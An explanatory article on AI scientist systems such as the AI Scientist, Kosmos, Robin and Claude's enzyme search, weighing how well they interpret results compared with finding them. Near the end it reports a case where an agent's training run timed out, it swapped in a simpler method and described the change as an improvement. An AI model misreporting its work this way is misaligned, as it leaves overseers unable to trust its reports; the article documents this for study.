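# AI scientist systems: empirical findings, theoretical interpretation and the handover to human researchers

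## What is an AI scientist system, and how does a finding differ from a theory?

An AI scientist system is an AI agent, or a team of agents, that carries a research project from a question to a written report. An agent is a program that chooses its next action instead of following a fixed script, and today it almost always runs on a large language model. The first systems to handle the whole process appeared in 2024 in machine learning, where every experiment runs on a computer. Later ones work on data from biology, medicine and materials science. A common view is that these systems produce the "what" of science (testable hypotheses and the results of the tests) and leave the "why" (general theory and what it means) to people. How accurate this view is depends on what the systems do and on what "why" means.

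### Steps and parts

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, the AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and its academic partners. A user names a subfield of machine learning. The system builds an archive of research ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, and searches a database of papers to discard ideas too close to published work. It then writes code, runs the experiments, plots the data and takes notes in the style of a laboratory journal. In the more open-ended of its two modes, the experiments branch like a tree and proceed in four stages: an initial investigation, the tuning of settings, the main experiments, and ablations (runs that leave out one component to see what it contributed). Each stage after the first starts from the best branch of the previous one. Finally, the system fills in a conference template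 section by section, looks for citations over 20 rounds, and passes the paper to an automated reviewer.

Other systems divide the work differently. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) sorts more than 50 of them by six stages: literature review, idea generation, experimental preparation, experimental execution, scientific writing and paper generation. Theory has no stage of its own, so any interpretation, meaning a statement of which explanation a result supports and how far it extends, has to happen somewhere between the experiment and the writing. A person may also provide the opening question. Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), a system built to find patterns in scientific data, starts from a scientist's research objective and dataset.

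The base model is the underlying language model, and the scaffold is everything engineers put around it: prompts, tools, memory and the division into roles. The distinction matters because when Lu and colleagues ran their system on a series of base models, the automated reviewer's scores rose with the newer ones. A scaffold can be quite simple. The scaffold in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) had six agent modules, four tools and a folder of shared files as its memory.

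Tools let the model act, for example by searching the literature, running code or, in some laboratories, controlling a robot. A language model loses track of earlier work over a long project, so the system also has a memory. Kosmos keeps a running store of findings, which its designers call a structured world model. In each cycle, the system launches up to ten analysis and reading tasks, adds summaries of their output to the store, and queries the store to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

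The remaining part is the critic, an agent that looks for faults in what the others produce. The system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) has a management agent, a research agent, a critic and a reviewer. A critic differs from a verifier, which is a procedure that determines whether an output is right, such as a proof checker or a laboratory measurement. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues warn in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) that self-critique is not an independent check. One of their examples is the chemistry agent ChemCrow, whose developers reported that GPT-4, grading its own work, could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones.

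The precursors of AI scientist systems date back to the 1970s. Langley's *BACON* (1977) described a program that looked for trends and constants in numerical data and defined new quantities from old ones until it found one that stayed constant. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (1979) described a later version that recovered forms of Kepler's third law and the ideal gas law. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reported on Adam, a robotic laboratory that studied baker's yeast. Adam formed hypotheses about which genes encode which enzymes, designed and ran experiments to test them, and interpreted the results. It repeated this cycle in a closed loop, with no human intervention between one experiment and the next hypothesis. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes whose genes were thought to be unknown, and its experiments supported 12 hypotheses that had no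 earlier evidence. Language models later made it possible for systems to go beyond a single narrow task. In 2023, Coscientist used one to plan and run chemical reactions, and a year later The AI Scientist linked the steps from idea to paper.

### Results and regularities

Adam found results, which are statements of what someone observed or what worked in a particular experiment or search. Each of its hypotheses paired one yeast gene with one class of enzyme. Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery*, point out that this was possible because Adam's logical model already contained the laws about those classes. Adam's task was abduction, which means looking for a fact that, given the laws, would explain an observation. It did not have to do induction, which means inferring a law from observations.

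According to the University of Cambridge (2009), two of its biologists helped build the model of yeast metabolism and later analysed Adam's hypotheses to find out why human scientists had missed these genes. Scientists probably missed them because the yeast genome holds duplicated genes with overlapping functions, and some of the enzymes catalyse more than one reaction. So the division between "what" and "why" already existed in 2009, though Adam's designers had more or less built it in.

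A regularity goes further than a result because it is a pattern that holds over many cases and lets one predict new ones, but it doesn't explain why the pattern holds. The Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* describes finding a regularity in data as finding a shorter representation from which one can reconstruct the data. In *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, Langley and Zytkow (1988) explain how the BACON program found regularities. If two quantities rise together, BACON looks at their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it looks at their product. If a quantity stays constant, BACON proposes a law.

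Suppose we give those rules each planet's average distance from the Sun, a, in astronomical units (1 AU is the Earth's distance), and the time it takes to complete one orbit, T, in years. T rises with a, so the program divides a by T. The ratio a/T falls as a rises, so the program multiplies a by a/T to get a²/T. This rises as a/T falls, so the program multiplies these two terms to get a³/T².

| Planet | a (AU) | T (years) | a/T | a²/T | a³/T² |
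|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.3871 | 0.2408 | 1.608 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

The last column shows Kepler's third law, which he published in 1619: the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance. For Mars, both a³ and T² are about 3.54. The rule predicts well. For example, an asteroid at 4 AU should take 8 years to orbit the Sun, since 4³ and 8² are both 64. But the rule doesn't explain why the distance is cubed and the period squared, or indicate where it might fail.

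Finding the pattern in a table like this one is not very hard. The program in *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) did it from 13 samples in about a minute. In Qin and Simon's *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 4 of 14 volunteers found the law from the numbers without knowing that they were about planets. *Prediction and Inference* (2024), discussing BACON, objects that Kepler's own problem was much harder. He had lists of where the planets appeared in the sky, as seen from a moving Earth, and had to guess that distance and period were the quantities to compare. BACON's users gave it both columns. When someone reports that a machine has rediscovered a law, it therefore matters who chose the variables.

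### What Newton's derivation adds

A theory states assumptions or mechanisms from which regularities follow, and the limits within which they apply. Langley and Zytkow treat description and explanation as two ends of a continuum. They place the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, near the descriptive end, and the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as colliding particles, near the explanatory end. A theory is formal if it is expressed as mathematics or a program, so that anyone can derive its consequences exactly. Newton's account of planetary motion is the classic example, and for a circular orbit the derivation takes only a few lines.

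Take a planet of mass m at distance a from the Sun, whose mass is M. In a time T the planet covers the circumference 2πa, so its speed is v = 2πa/T. Motion in a circle requires an acceleration toward the centre of v²/a, which here is 4π²a/T². Newton's law of gravitation gives a force of GMm/a², where G is a constant of nature, and dividing the force by m gives an acceleration of GM/a². The two accelerations must be equal:

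4π²a/T² = GM/a², and therefore T² = 4π²a³/GM.

Kepler's rule follows, because 4π²/GM is the same number for every planet. The planet's own mass has cancelled, which explains why small Mercury and huge Jupiter obey one rule. (For an ellipse the formula is the same, with a as half the long axis, but the proof is longer.)

The derivation also gives results that Kepler's table could not, such as the mass of the Sun. Using the orbit of Mars in the formula, in metres and seconds, gives M as about 1.99 × 10³⁰ kilograms.

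Another is the moons of Jupiter. A rule about planets implies nothing about moons, but in the formula M is the mass of whatever body is at the centre, so the moons should follow the same rule with a different constant, and they do. Io, at 421,800 kilometres from Jupiter, takes 1.769 days to go round, and Callisto, at 1,882,700 kilometres, takes 16.69. In years and AU, T²/a³ is about 1,047 for both moons and 1 for the planets, so Jupiter must have about 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass. Newton made this calculation in Proposition 8 of the *Principia*'s third book and got 1/1,067, within two per cent of the modern figure. He and other astronomers already knew how the moons moved, and the same book lists their motions as its first "phenomenon". The gain was that one law now covered both the planets and the moons, and also gave Jupiter's mass.

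A theory also lets us use some of the apparent noise around a regularity as evidence, including small departures from Kepler's rule. A planet pulls on the Sun as the Sun pulls on it, and once both bodies move, M in the formula becomes M + m. For Jupiter this raises a³/T² from 1 to 1.00096. The 1.001 in the table looks like rounding error, and a program searching for constants would reasonably ignore it, but the difference is real. Jupiter completes its orbit of 4,333 days about two days sooner than Kepler's rule predicts. The planets also pull on one another, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune by working back from small irregularities in the motion of Uranus.

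Programs can also do part of this work. The one in *AI Descartes* (2021) starts from six axioms and measurements of masses, distances and periods. It looks for formulas that fit the data and computes how far each one is from a formula that the axioms imply. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023) adds an incorrect formula to the axioms; its method uses the data to exclude that formula and derives Kepler's law from the others. Both programs were given their axioms, which in AI Descartes include the law of gravitation. Researchers have since tested whether language models can come up with such a law from the orbits alone.

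A theory can also leave some "why" questions unanswered. Newton's readers wanted to know how the Sun could pull on a planet across empty space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* notes that his theory remained in dispute for most of the 18th century, largely because it had no mechanism. Einstein's general relativity later made it possible to derive the inverse-square law, which Newton had assumed, as an approximation. Regularities and theories therefore differ by degree in how much they explain, and the claim that "machines find regularities and people find theories" should be checked for each output.

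### Understanding

Someone can have a theory and still not understand it. As a working definition, a person or community understands a claim if they can explain it, apply it to new cases, and defend or contest it. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) uses a sharper test from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, under which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". For example, someone who passes this test for Newton's theory of gravity can say at once that the year would be shorter if the Sun were heavier, or that a satellite in a higher orbit takes longer to go round.

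By this standard, a great discovery may bring no understanding. Krenn and colleagues imagine a machine that finds the world's best battery material. If chemists could not use the principle behind it elsewhere without a computer, they would have the material but no new understanding. As of 2022, Krenn and colleagues knew of computers that had served as a kind of microscope or as a source of ideas that people then developed, but of none that had itself understood anything.

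The test depends only on what someone can do, so in principle it also applies to machines. It is awkward to use on them, however, because a computer can always perform the exact calculation. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, therefore recast it as a test of teaching, related to the Turing test, and concede that nobody can run it on a large scale.

### Three readings of "humans supply the why"

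The claim can mean that AI scientist systems find results and perhaps regularities, but the theory has to come from a human. A philosopher writing in Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress* takes a broad version of this view, that AI can assist with tasks within science but is far from automating science and may never do so. The word "never" makes the claim fragile, because it would be refuted by one theory that a machine worked out, that nobody had built into it and that survived testing. The milder claim, that machines seldom do this at present, depends on the number of cases, so a single success would barely weaken it.

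It can also mean that people judge the explanation. On this view, a machine may propose any number of theories, but someone has to decide which one to accept and how far to trust it. Gower and colleagues say this decision involves accuracy, consistency within the theory and with neighbouring theories, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Unless designers build these values into a robot scientist, they argue, its work will depend on human evaluation, and scientists themselves disagree about how to weigh them. The burden of judging is growing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. Ding and colleagues coded 24 working systems, mostly in computing research, and found that none from the language-model era had demonstrated an externally validated check inside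 its loop. A verifier, or even a model acting as critic, would count against the claim that people must judge explanations if its verdicts on them proved as reliable as those of experts.

It can also mean that people understand the explanation. On this reading, an explanation fulfils its role in science only when some human community can understand and use it, regardless of who wrote it or what checked it. Krenn and Champion describe computer-designed physics experiments that no person had been able to find, and say that it usually takes weeks to understand how one works. Progress in producing or checking theories does not refute this reading and may make the problem worse, because more explanations would be waiting to be understood. The reading is also partly a claim about what science is for, and why people should understand an explanation is a separate question from whether they do.

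One of these readings can easily be false while another is true. Suppose a program in 1650 had produced Newton's law of gravitation from Kepler's figures alone. The claim about production would have been false from that day. A second program could have tested the law against a table of Jupiter's moons. That would have settled much of the judging, but not the dispute over whether a pull across empty space explains anything. It might still have been years before anyone could see from the formula, without calculating, why the outer planets move slowly.

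## What have end-to-end systems found, and how good are their interpretations?

AI scientist systems have so far reported modest findings: a training method that failed, a drug that helps cells in a dish, patterns in biological data, and an enzyme system with no known function. Most of these reports also include an explanation written by the system, but how often those explanations are right needs checking.

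### A failed training method and an eye drug

In 2025, the AI Scientist's developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. They had given the system the workshop's theme, let it choose its own projects, and picked the three manuscripts they thought best. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

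In that paper, the system added a penalty to a neural network's training to make the network better at combining familiar parts in new ways, but the penalty did not help. The system wrote its own interpretation of the result, but there was little to explain, and acceptance at a workshop is weak evidence that an interpretation is correct. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, see a more general problem: systems that experiment only on computers typically produce findings that predict well but leave out the underlying causes.

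Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, went further towards identifying a cause. Its developers set it to work on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and proposed treating the disease by helping cells behind the retina clear away the debris that light-sensing cells shed. It suggested drugs, people tested them on cultured cells, and Robin analysed the data and suggested more. In 2025 the developers reported a promising candidate, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma.

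To find out how the drug worked, Robin also proposed measuring which genes became more active in treated cells. Its analysis picked out ABCA1, the gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. This is a fairly good clue to the mechanism, but a gene can respond to a drug without causing the drug's benefit. To test whether ABCA1 matters, someone would have to disable the gene and see whether the drug still worked. Robin generated the hypotheses, chose the experiments and made the first guess at an explanation, while people chose the disease and did the laboratory work.

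### Kosmos and the 58% figure

Robin's agents shared little of what they learned with one another. The same group's next system, Kosmos, addresses this with its structured world model, a running store of findings shared by the agents that analyse data and the agents that read papers. They can therefore connect a pattern from an early analysis to a relevant paper many cycles later. Mitchener and colleagues report that an average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches and can last up to 12 hours.

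In one example, neuroscientists switched on a group of neurons that lets mice cool down to about 22 °C, and the cooled mice suffered less brain injury. Mice with the same neurons switched on but kept warm did no better than untreated mice on behavioural tests, so the protection seemed to depend on the cold. The team then measured small molecules in the brains. Kosmos received these measurements before the team had published anything, and its task was to identify the metabolic changes that made the protection possible.

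Kosmos found that the ingredients of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had become scarcer while nucleotides themselves had become more abundant. Its literature agent found papers on nucleotide salvage, in which cells recycle old parts to save energy when they are cold or short of oxygen. Kosmos then tested whether the cells were instead making more nucleotides from scratch, in which case the amounts of product should rise and fall with the amounts of starting material. It found no strong relationship between the two, so it ruled out this explanation and concluded that the cells were using salvage. The neuroscientists had independently reached much the same conclusion.

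The data didn't justify ruling out the rival explanation, production from scratch. The measurements showed how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it or using it up. A substance's level can stay the same while cells make it and use it up quickly, so a missing correlation doesn't exclude production from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge this and say that settling the question would require measurements over time.

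People had worked out much of the explanation before Kosmos started. They had found the protective effect and traced it to the cold, and their objective already assumed that the answer lay in metabolism.

To measure how common errors are, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports that they considered representative. They asked expert scientists to check each statement without seeing the code or the paper behind it. An expert marked a statement as supported if their own analysis reproduced it or if they found backing in the literature. Overall, 79.4% of the statements passed. The paper gives the rates by type as percentages, and only one set of whole numbers fits them:

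| Type of statement | Supported | Checked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis (interpreting the two together) | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 | 102 | 79.4% |

This table is probably the most direct evidence for the common view that machines are better at finding what happens than at explaining why. But it includes only 19 interpretive statements, so the true rate for such statements could plausibly be anywhere between about 36% and 77%. The evidence for a gap between interpretation and data analysis is stronger, since chance alone would produce a gap this wide in only about 1 in 50 samples. However, that calculation assumes the statements are independent, and they are not, because they come from the same three reports.

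The test may also underrate interpretations. An expert can rerun an analysis or look up a citation, but an interpretation that is correct and new will not be in the literature yet. Kosmos links every statement in a report to code or a paper, so readers can easily trace the evidence behind an interpretation, but they still have to judge whether that evidence supports the conclusion.

Kosmos is best known for seven discoveries. Three reproduce findings that scientists had already made. In one of these, Kosmos analysed sensor readings from a solar cell laboratory and found, among other results, that a cell's maximum current falls linearly as solvent vapour in the air increases. This regularity is useful to anyone making solar cells, but it does not explain what the vapour does to the material. Two others add support to existing discoveries. In one, Kosmos produced statistical evidence that high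 blood levels of an enzyme called SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle.

Another run developed a method of analysis. Mitchener and colleagues classify only the remaining discovery, a mechanism by which neurons age, as both clinically relevant and previously unknown to human researchers. The seven findings are successes that experts in each field independently analysed and corroborated, so the 57.9% is a better guide to what a user should expect from an ordinary Kosmos report.

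### Three psychology studies at $114 each

The system in Wehr and colleagues collected its own data from people, whereas Kosmos works with data that others have collected. It had more than 50 agents running on commercial language models, the newest from 2025, and it produced three complete manuscripts on memory and mental imagery. A study took about 17 hours and cost about $114 in computing. Participant payments came to about $4,500, roughly 40 times the computing cost.

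People set the limits of the research by supplying two computer tasks and a questionnaire. One task was on how precisely participants remembered what they had seen, the other was on rotating shapes in the mind, and the questionnaire asked how vivid their mental images were. People also obtained ethics approval, launched the experiment by hand and monitored messages from participants. Within those limits, the system chose the questions, calculated how many participants it needed, planned and ran the analysis, and wrote the papers. Afterwards, people chose between versions of some figures.

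The experiment recruited 288 people, 277 of whom provided usable data. Only Study 1 collected data, and Studies 2 and 3 reused it. This left Study 3 well short of the 566 participants the system had calculated it needed.

The results were mostly null. In Study 1, people with more precise visual memory were no better at mental rotation. In Study 2, people with vivid imagery were no more influenced by what they had seen on the previous trial. In Study 3, memory precision was only negligibly related to wider spatial ability.

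Null results are hard to interpret, because two different things can cause them. Two abilities may be unrelated, or the tests may be too noisy to show that they are related. Psychologists have a standard formula for the effect of noise:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a test ranks people. If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.5, but each test has a reliability of only 0.4, we should observe a correlation of about 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A task can also show a very dependable effect on average and still have low reliability, which psychologists call the reliability paradox. This happens when everyone responds in much the same way, because there is then little to rank them by.

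In Study 1, the system calculated how reliable its measures were and attributed the null result to this paradox. In Study 2, it wrote several paragraphs about reliability but never tested it or considered how the problem might affect its own result. It still concluded that the result challenged theories in which imagery and perception share the same mechanisms. Expert reviewers of the manuscripts found such theoretical conclusions far too confident.

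The reviewers found other faults of the same kind. In Study 3, the system applied a theory of visual memory to spatial tasks, which the theory was not about, and presented a link between imagery and memory precision as new without mentioning closely related work. In Study 2, it misdescribed a debate about how working memory divides its resources. Studies 2 and 3 contained interpretations that the data did not support. The reviewers also found statistical faults. In Study 1, the system failed to discuss a significant relationship shown in its own table, and in Study 2 it treated two perfectly correlated quantities as independent.

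The reviewers did praise a theoretical passage in Study 3, which suggested that differences in neural efficiency might explain the weak relationships. They called it innovative and well grounded. They also thought the research questions were original and the data cleaning thorough. Overall, they judged the system strongest on rigour and comprehensiveness, but found that it had trouble with subtle theoretical distinctions and long-running debates.

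The division of computing time may be part of the reason. Data analysis took about eight and a half hours and cost about $53 per study. The evaluation step, in which the system assesses its findings and decides whether to revise a theory or run another experiment, took about six minutes and cost about 66 cents. That step follows a decision tree with fixed statistical thresholds. For example, strong evidence for a null result that conflicts with an established theory triggers a revision of the theory. Some interpretation also takes place during analysis and writing, so it takes more than six minutes in total, but the designers clearly put most of their effort into other parts of the system.

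Wehr and colleagues also repeated Study 3 five times, starting each time after the system had chosen the question. The analyses differed considerably, but all five reached the same broad conclusions. This suggests that the conclusions didn't depend much on chance in any one run, but the theoretical interpretation could still be wrong, because a misunderstanding in the underlying models could recur every time.

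Four of the seven authors work for Explore Science, the Brisbane company that owns the system and paid for the research. They describe its theoretical reasoning as comparable to that of experienced researchers, with limitations, and add that human authors also misrepresent theories and contradict themselves. Human authors surely do, but the reviewers read only the three machine-written manuscripts, so the study did not compare them with human work. The criticisms deserve more weight than the praise because the company had no reason to exaggerate them.

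### An enzyme system that nobody can explain yet

The models behind Kosmos and the psychology studies are now more than a year old. More recently, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that agents running its Claude model had made a discovery in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents were looking for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. CRISPR is a bacterial immune system that stores fragments of viral DNA between repeated sequences and uses RNA copies of the fragments to guide an enzyme that cuts matching viruses. Biologists turned it into a tool for editing genes.

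Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes a search for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Anthropic's scientists set the task in one brief, and the agents then worked for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions without human input. In each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They gathered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and sent 19 reports to people for review.

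The most interesting report began as a digression, when an agent reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic's scientists named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats.

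Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that that moment matters because ordinary software for searching DNA databases sorts its hits by features specified in advance, so it misses any oddity that nobody thought to specify. Biologists have had to find those by eye, and there is far too much DNA for them to examine. The team also traced the agent's remark to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Claude had not been told to look for repeats, which makes this a better example of noticing than Adam's yeast hypotheses, where the designers had fixed the form of the answer.

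The AI system found ART's parts, but nobody has worked out how ART works. Human scientists did all the laboratory work and showed that cells copy the row of repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the RNAs direct the enzyme, but they have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs. The partner gene's role is also unknown. After revising its announcement in late October, Anthropic still described ART's function as unknown.

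This doesn't tell us much about whether Claude is bad at explanation, because no one had yet done the experiments that would reveal ART's function, so neither a person nor a machine had much to interpret. Kosmos, by contrast, had relevant data and sometimes drew the wrong conclusion.

### Was it the machine's discovery?

Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports on a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. But Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, read the material and called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery, according to Zhang Mengran's *AI Agents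 Autonomously Discover an Unknown Enzyme System* (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

The history of CRISPR offers some support to each side. Japanese researchers came across its repeats in 1987 but could not say what they were for. In 2005 several groups noticed that the sequences between the repeats matched viruses, and in 2007 an experiment showed that these sequences protect bacteria from infection. It took twenty years of work to get from the pattern to its explanation, and most of the credit has gone to people who came later. But those people needed something to explain, and the biologists who kept returning to the unexplained pattern were right to do so.

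A second dispute is about who saw ART first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern. The team had studied these enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) places the earlier description in unpublished doctoral work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had also been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations, which the company denies.

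The source of the idea matters more than its date for judging what machines can do. If Claude found ART without help from Mestre's work, his earlier find means the company wasn't first, but Claude's find is still evidence of its ability. Mitchener and colleagues count it in Kosmos's favour that it reproduced unpublished results. If the idea had reached Claude through Mestre's chats, the find would be much weaker evidence that the model can notice such things itself. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did, because the answer depends on the company's records of its own training data.

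### The runs that nobody publishes

In all these cases, people set the limits of the search, whether by a workshop theme, a disease, a dataset, a fixed set of tasks or a written brief, and decided which outputs to make public. The AI Scientist's developers picked three manuscripts from a larger number. Anthropic's announcement is about one system out of 19 reports. Kosmos's seven discoveries are highlights from its collaborations. This selection isn't improper, since human scientists also publish their best work, but it means that a list of discoveries doesn't show how often a system succeeds. A system that is right one time in 20 will produce about five impressive papers if it is run 100 times.

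How much failed attempts matter depends on how results are verified. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate with very little effort. In those two fields, the number of failures before a success doesn't affect whether the success is real. For example, a proof that passes the check is valid however many attempts came before it.

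In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. A result that hasn't been checked may be due to chance. If each of the 166 data analyses in an average Kosmos run were a single test at the usual 5% significance threshold, about eight would appear to find an effect even in a dataset that contained none. A language model could write a reasonable explanation for any of these false positives. Independent checks, like those on Kosmos's seven discoveries, can catch them but take up experts' time. Zitnik notes that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists, but still calls the evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "often anecdotal".

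Researchers occasionally publish failure rates. When Wehr and colleagues removed the agents that review the system's methods, one of three repeat runs failed completely, and the same happened when they removed the reviewers of the analysis or of the writing. Trehan and Chopra used a simple scaffold and reported all four of their attempts to produce a paper. Three broke down before the end. The fourth led to a paper that was accepted by a conference for AI-written research, and someone who saw only that paper could not have known about the three failures.

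## Can agents answer an open research question, or only carry out the experiments?

AI agents can now do almost all the practical work of a research project in computing, but they rarely answer an open question well enough to satisfy the people who asked it. A question is open when it has no set method and no score to improve, so whoever takes it on must also decide what counts as an answer. Because no program can mark the result, several developers have turned to peer review.

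### What an acceptance is worth

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tested its own reviewing in 2014 and again in 2021 by sending the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. For example, if each committee accepts 25 out of 100 papers and they disagree about 25, then the second committee rejects roughly 12 of the first committee's 25 choices, and most of the decisions they agree on are rejections.

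Machine-written papers cost so little to produce that unreported failures are a problem here too. In 2025, Intology's system Zochi got a paper into the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research. People helped prepare the manuscript. We can't tell from the acceptance how many earlier submissions, if any, failed.

An accepted paper may be the only success among several attempts. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts by Trehan and Chopra at research with AI agents, of which one produced a finished paper. The conference that accepted it took 48 of 254 submissions. Three AI reviewers and one human praised the paper's careful negative result, that a certain method of detecting attempts to make a chatbot break its rules doesn't work well. In one of the failed attempts, the agent was meant to combine two published planning methods. Its training run timed out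 with 1% of the steps done, so it substituted a simpler method and described the change as an improvement. In another case, the system kept testing hypotheses although its baseline performed 95% below published benchmarks, which made every comparison with that baseline meaningless. People, rather than the system, stopped most of the failing experiments.

The alternative to peer review is a benchmark with an automatic score. Such benchmarks are objective and easy to repeat, but they work only where someone has already defined a numerical measure of success.

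### Two questions the agents could not look up

Kirgis and colleagues tried a third method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They take the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, give it to an agent with plenty of time and money, and ask the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same problem.

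The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. In one, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere investigate whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits that people can measure and control by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The other, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues, is about models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data stop resembling the old. The task was to design an alarm that detects this loss without access to the right answers, isn't triggered by harmless changes in the data, and uses something specific to this type of model.

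Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 of model credits, time on GPUs (the chips that run AI experiments), its own computer and web access. It could start subagents and get reviews from three outside AI tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF. Nobody hinted at a promising approach, but the team intervened three times: to fix a bug in the scaffold, to add the sixth day, and to ask for a rewrite because the first versions were unreadable.

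The lead authors of the original papers gave these scores:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Alarm for TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and a 1 means "strong reject". But the agents had completed all the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and typeset complete papers. In a survey before the runs, nine of the eleven team members and collaborators who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas.

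Nguyen's review is the more useful of the two for separating results from interpretation. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked better than simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen agreed that these signals don't work, which he knew from his own research. But he objected to inferring from a few failures that success was impossible, calling this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

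### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and found five recurring failures. The most basic was poor judgement about what a publishable answer requires. In the personality study, the agent picked five traits, including "cheerful" and "verbose", with no theory behind the choice. It trained the model on cheerful text, then measured cheerfulness mainly by counting words from a list of cheerful words. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that this measure could be circular, since training on such text would raise the count even if nothing deeper had changed.

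The agents also responded to criticism without imagination. In 15 rounds of revision, the review subagent never accepted a draft, and its objections were often right. It told the TabPFN agent that failure with six hand-designed statistics did not show that the approach had no advantage, and Nguyen later said nearly the same thing. Instead of designing a stronger test, the agent added caveats and narrowed its claims until they were honest but uninteresting. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of agents on realistic scientific workflows, describes a related habit in which agents check whether their code runs and their files exist, but seldom whether the result fits the evidence.

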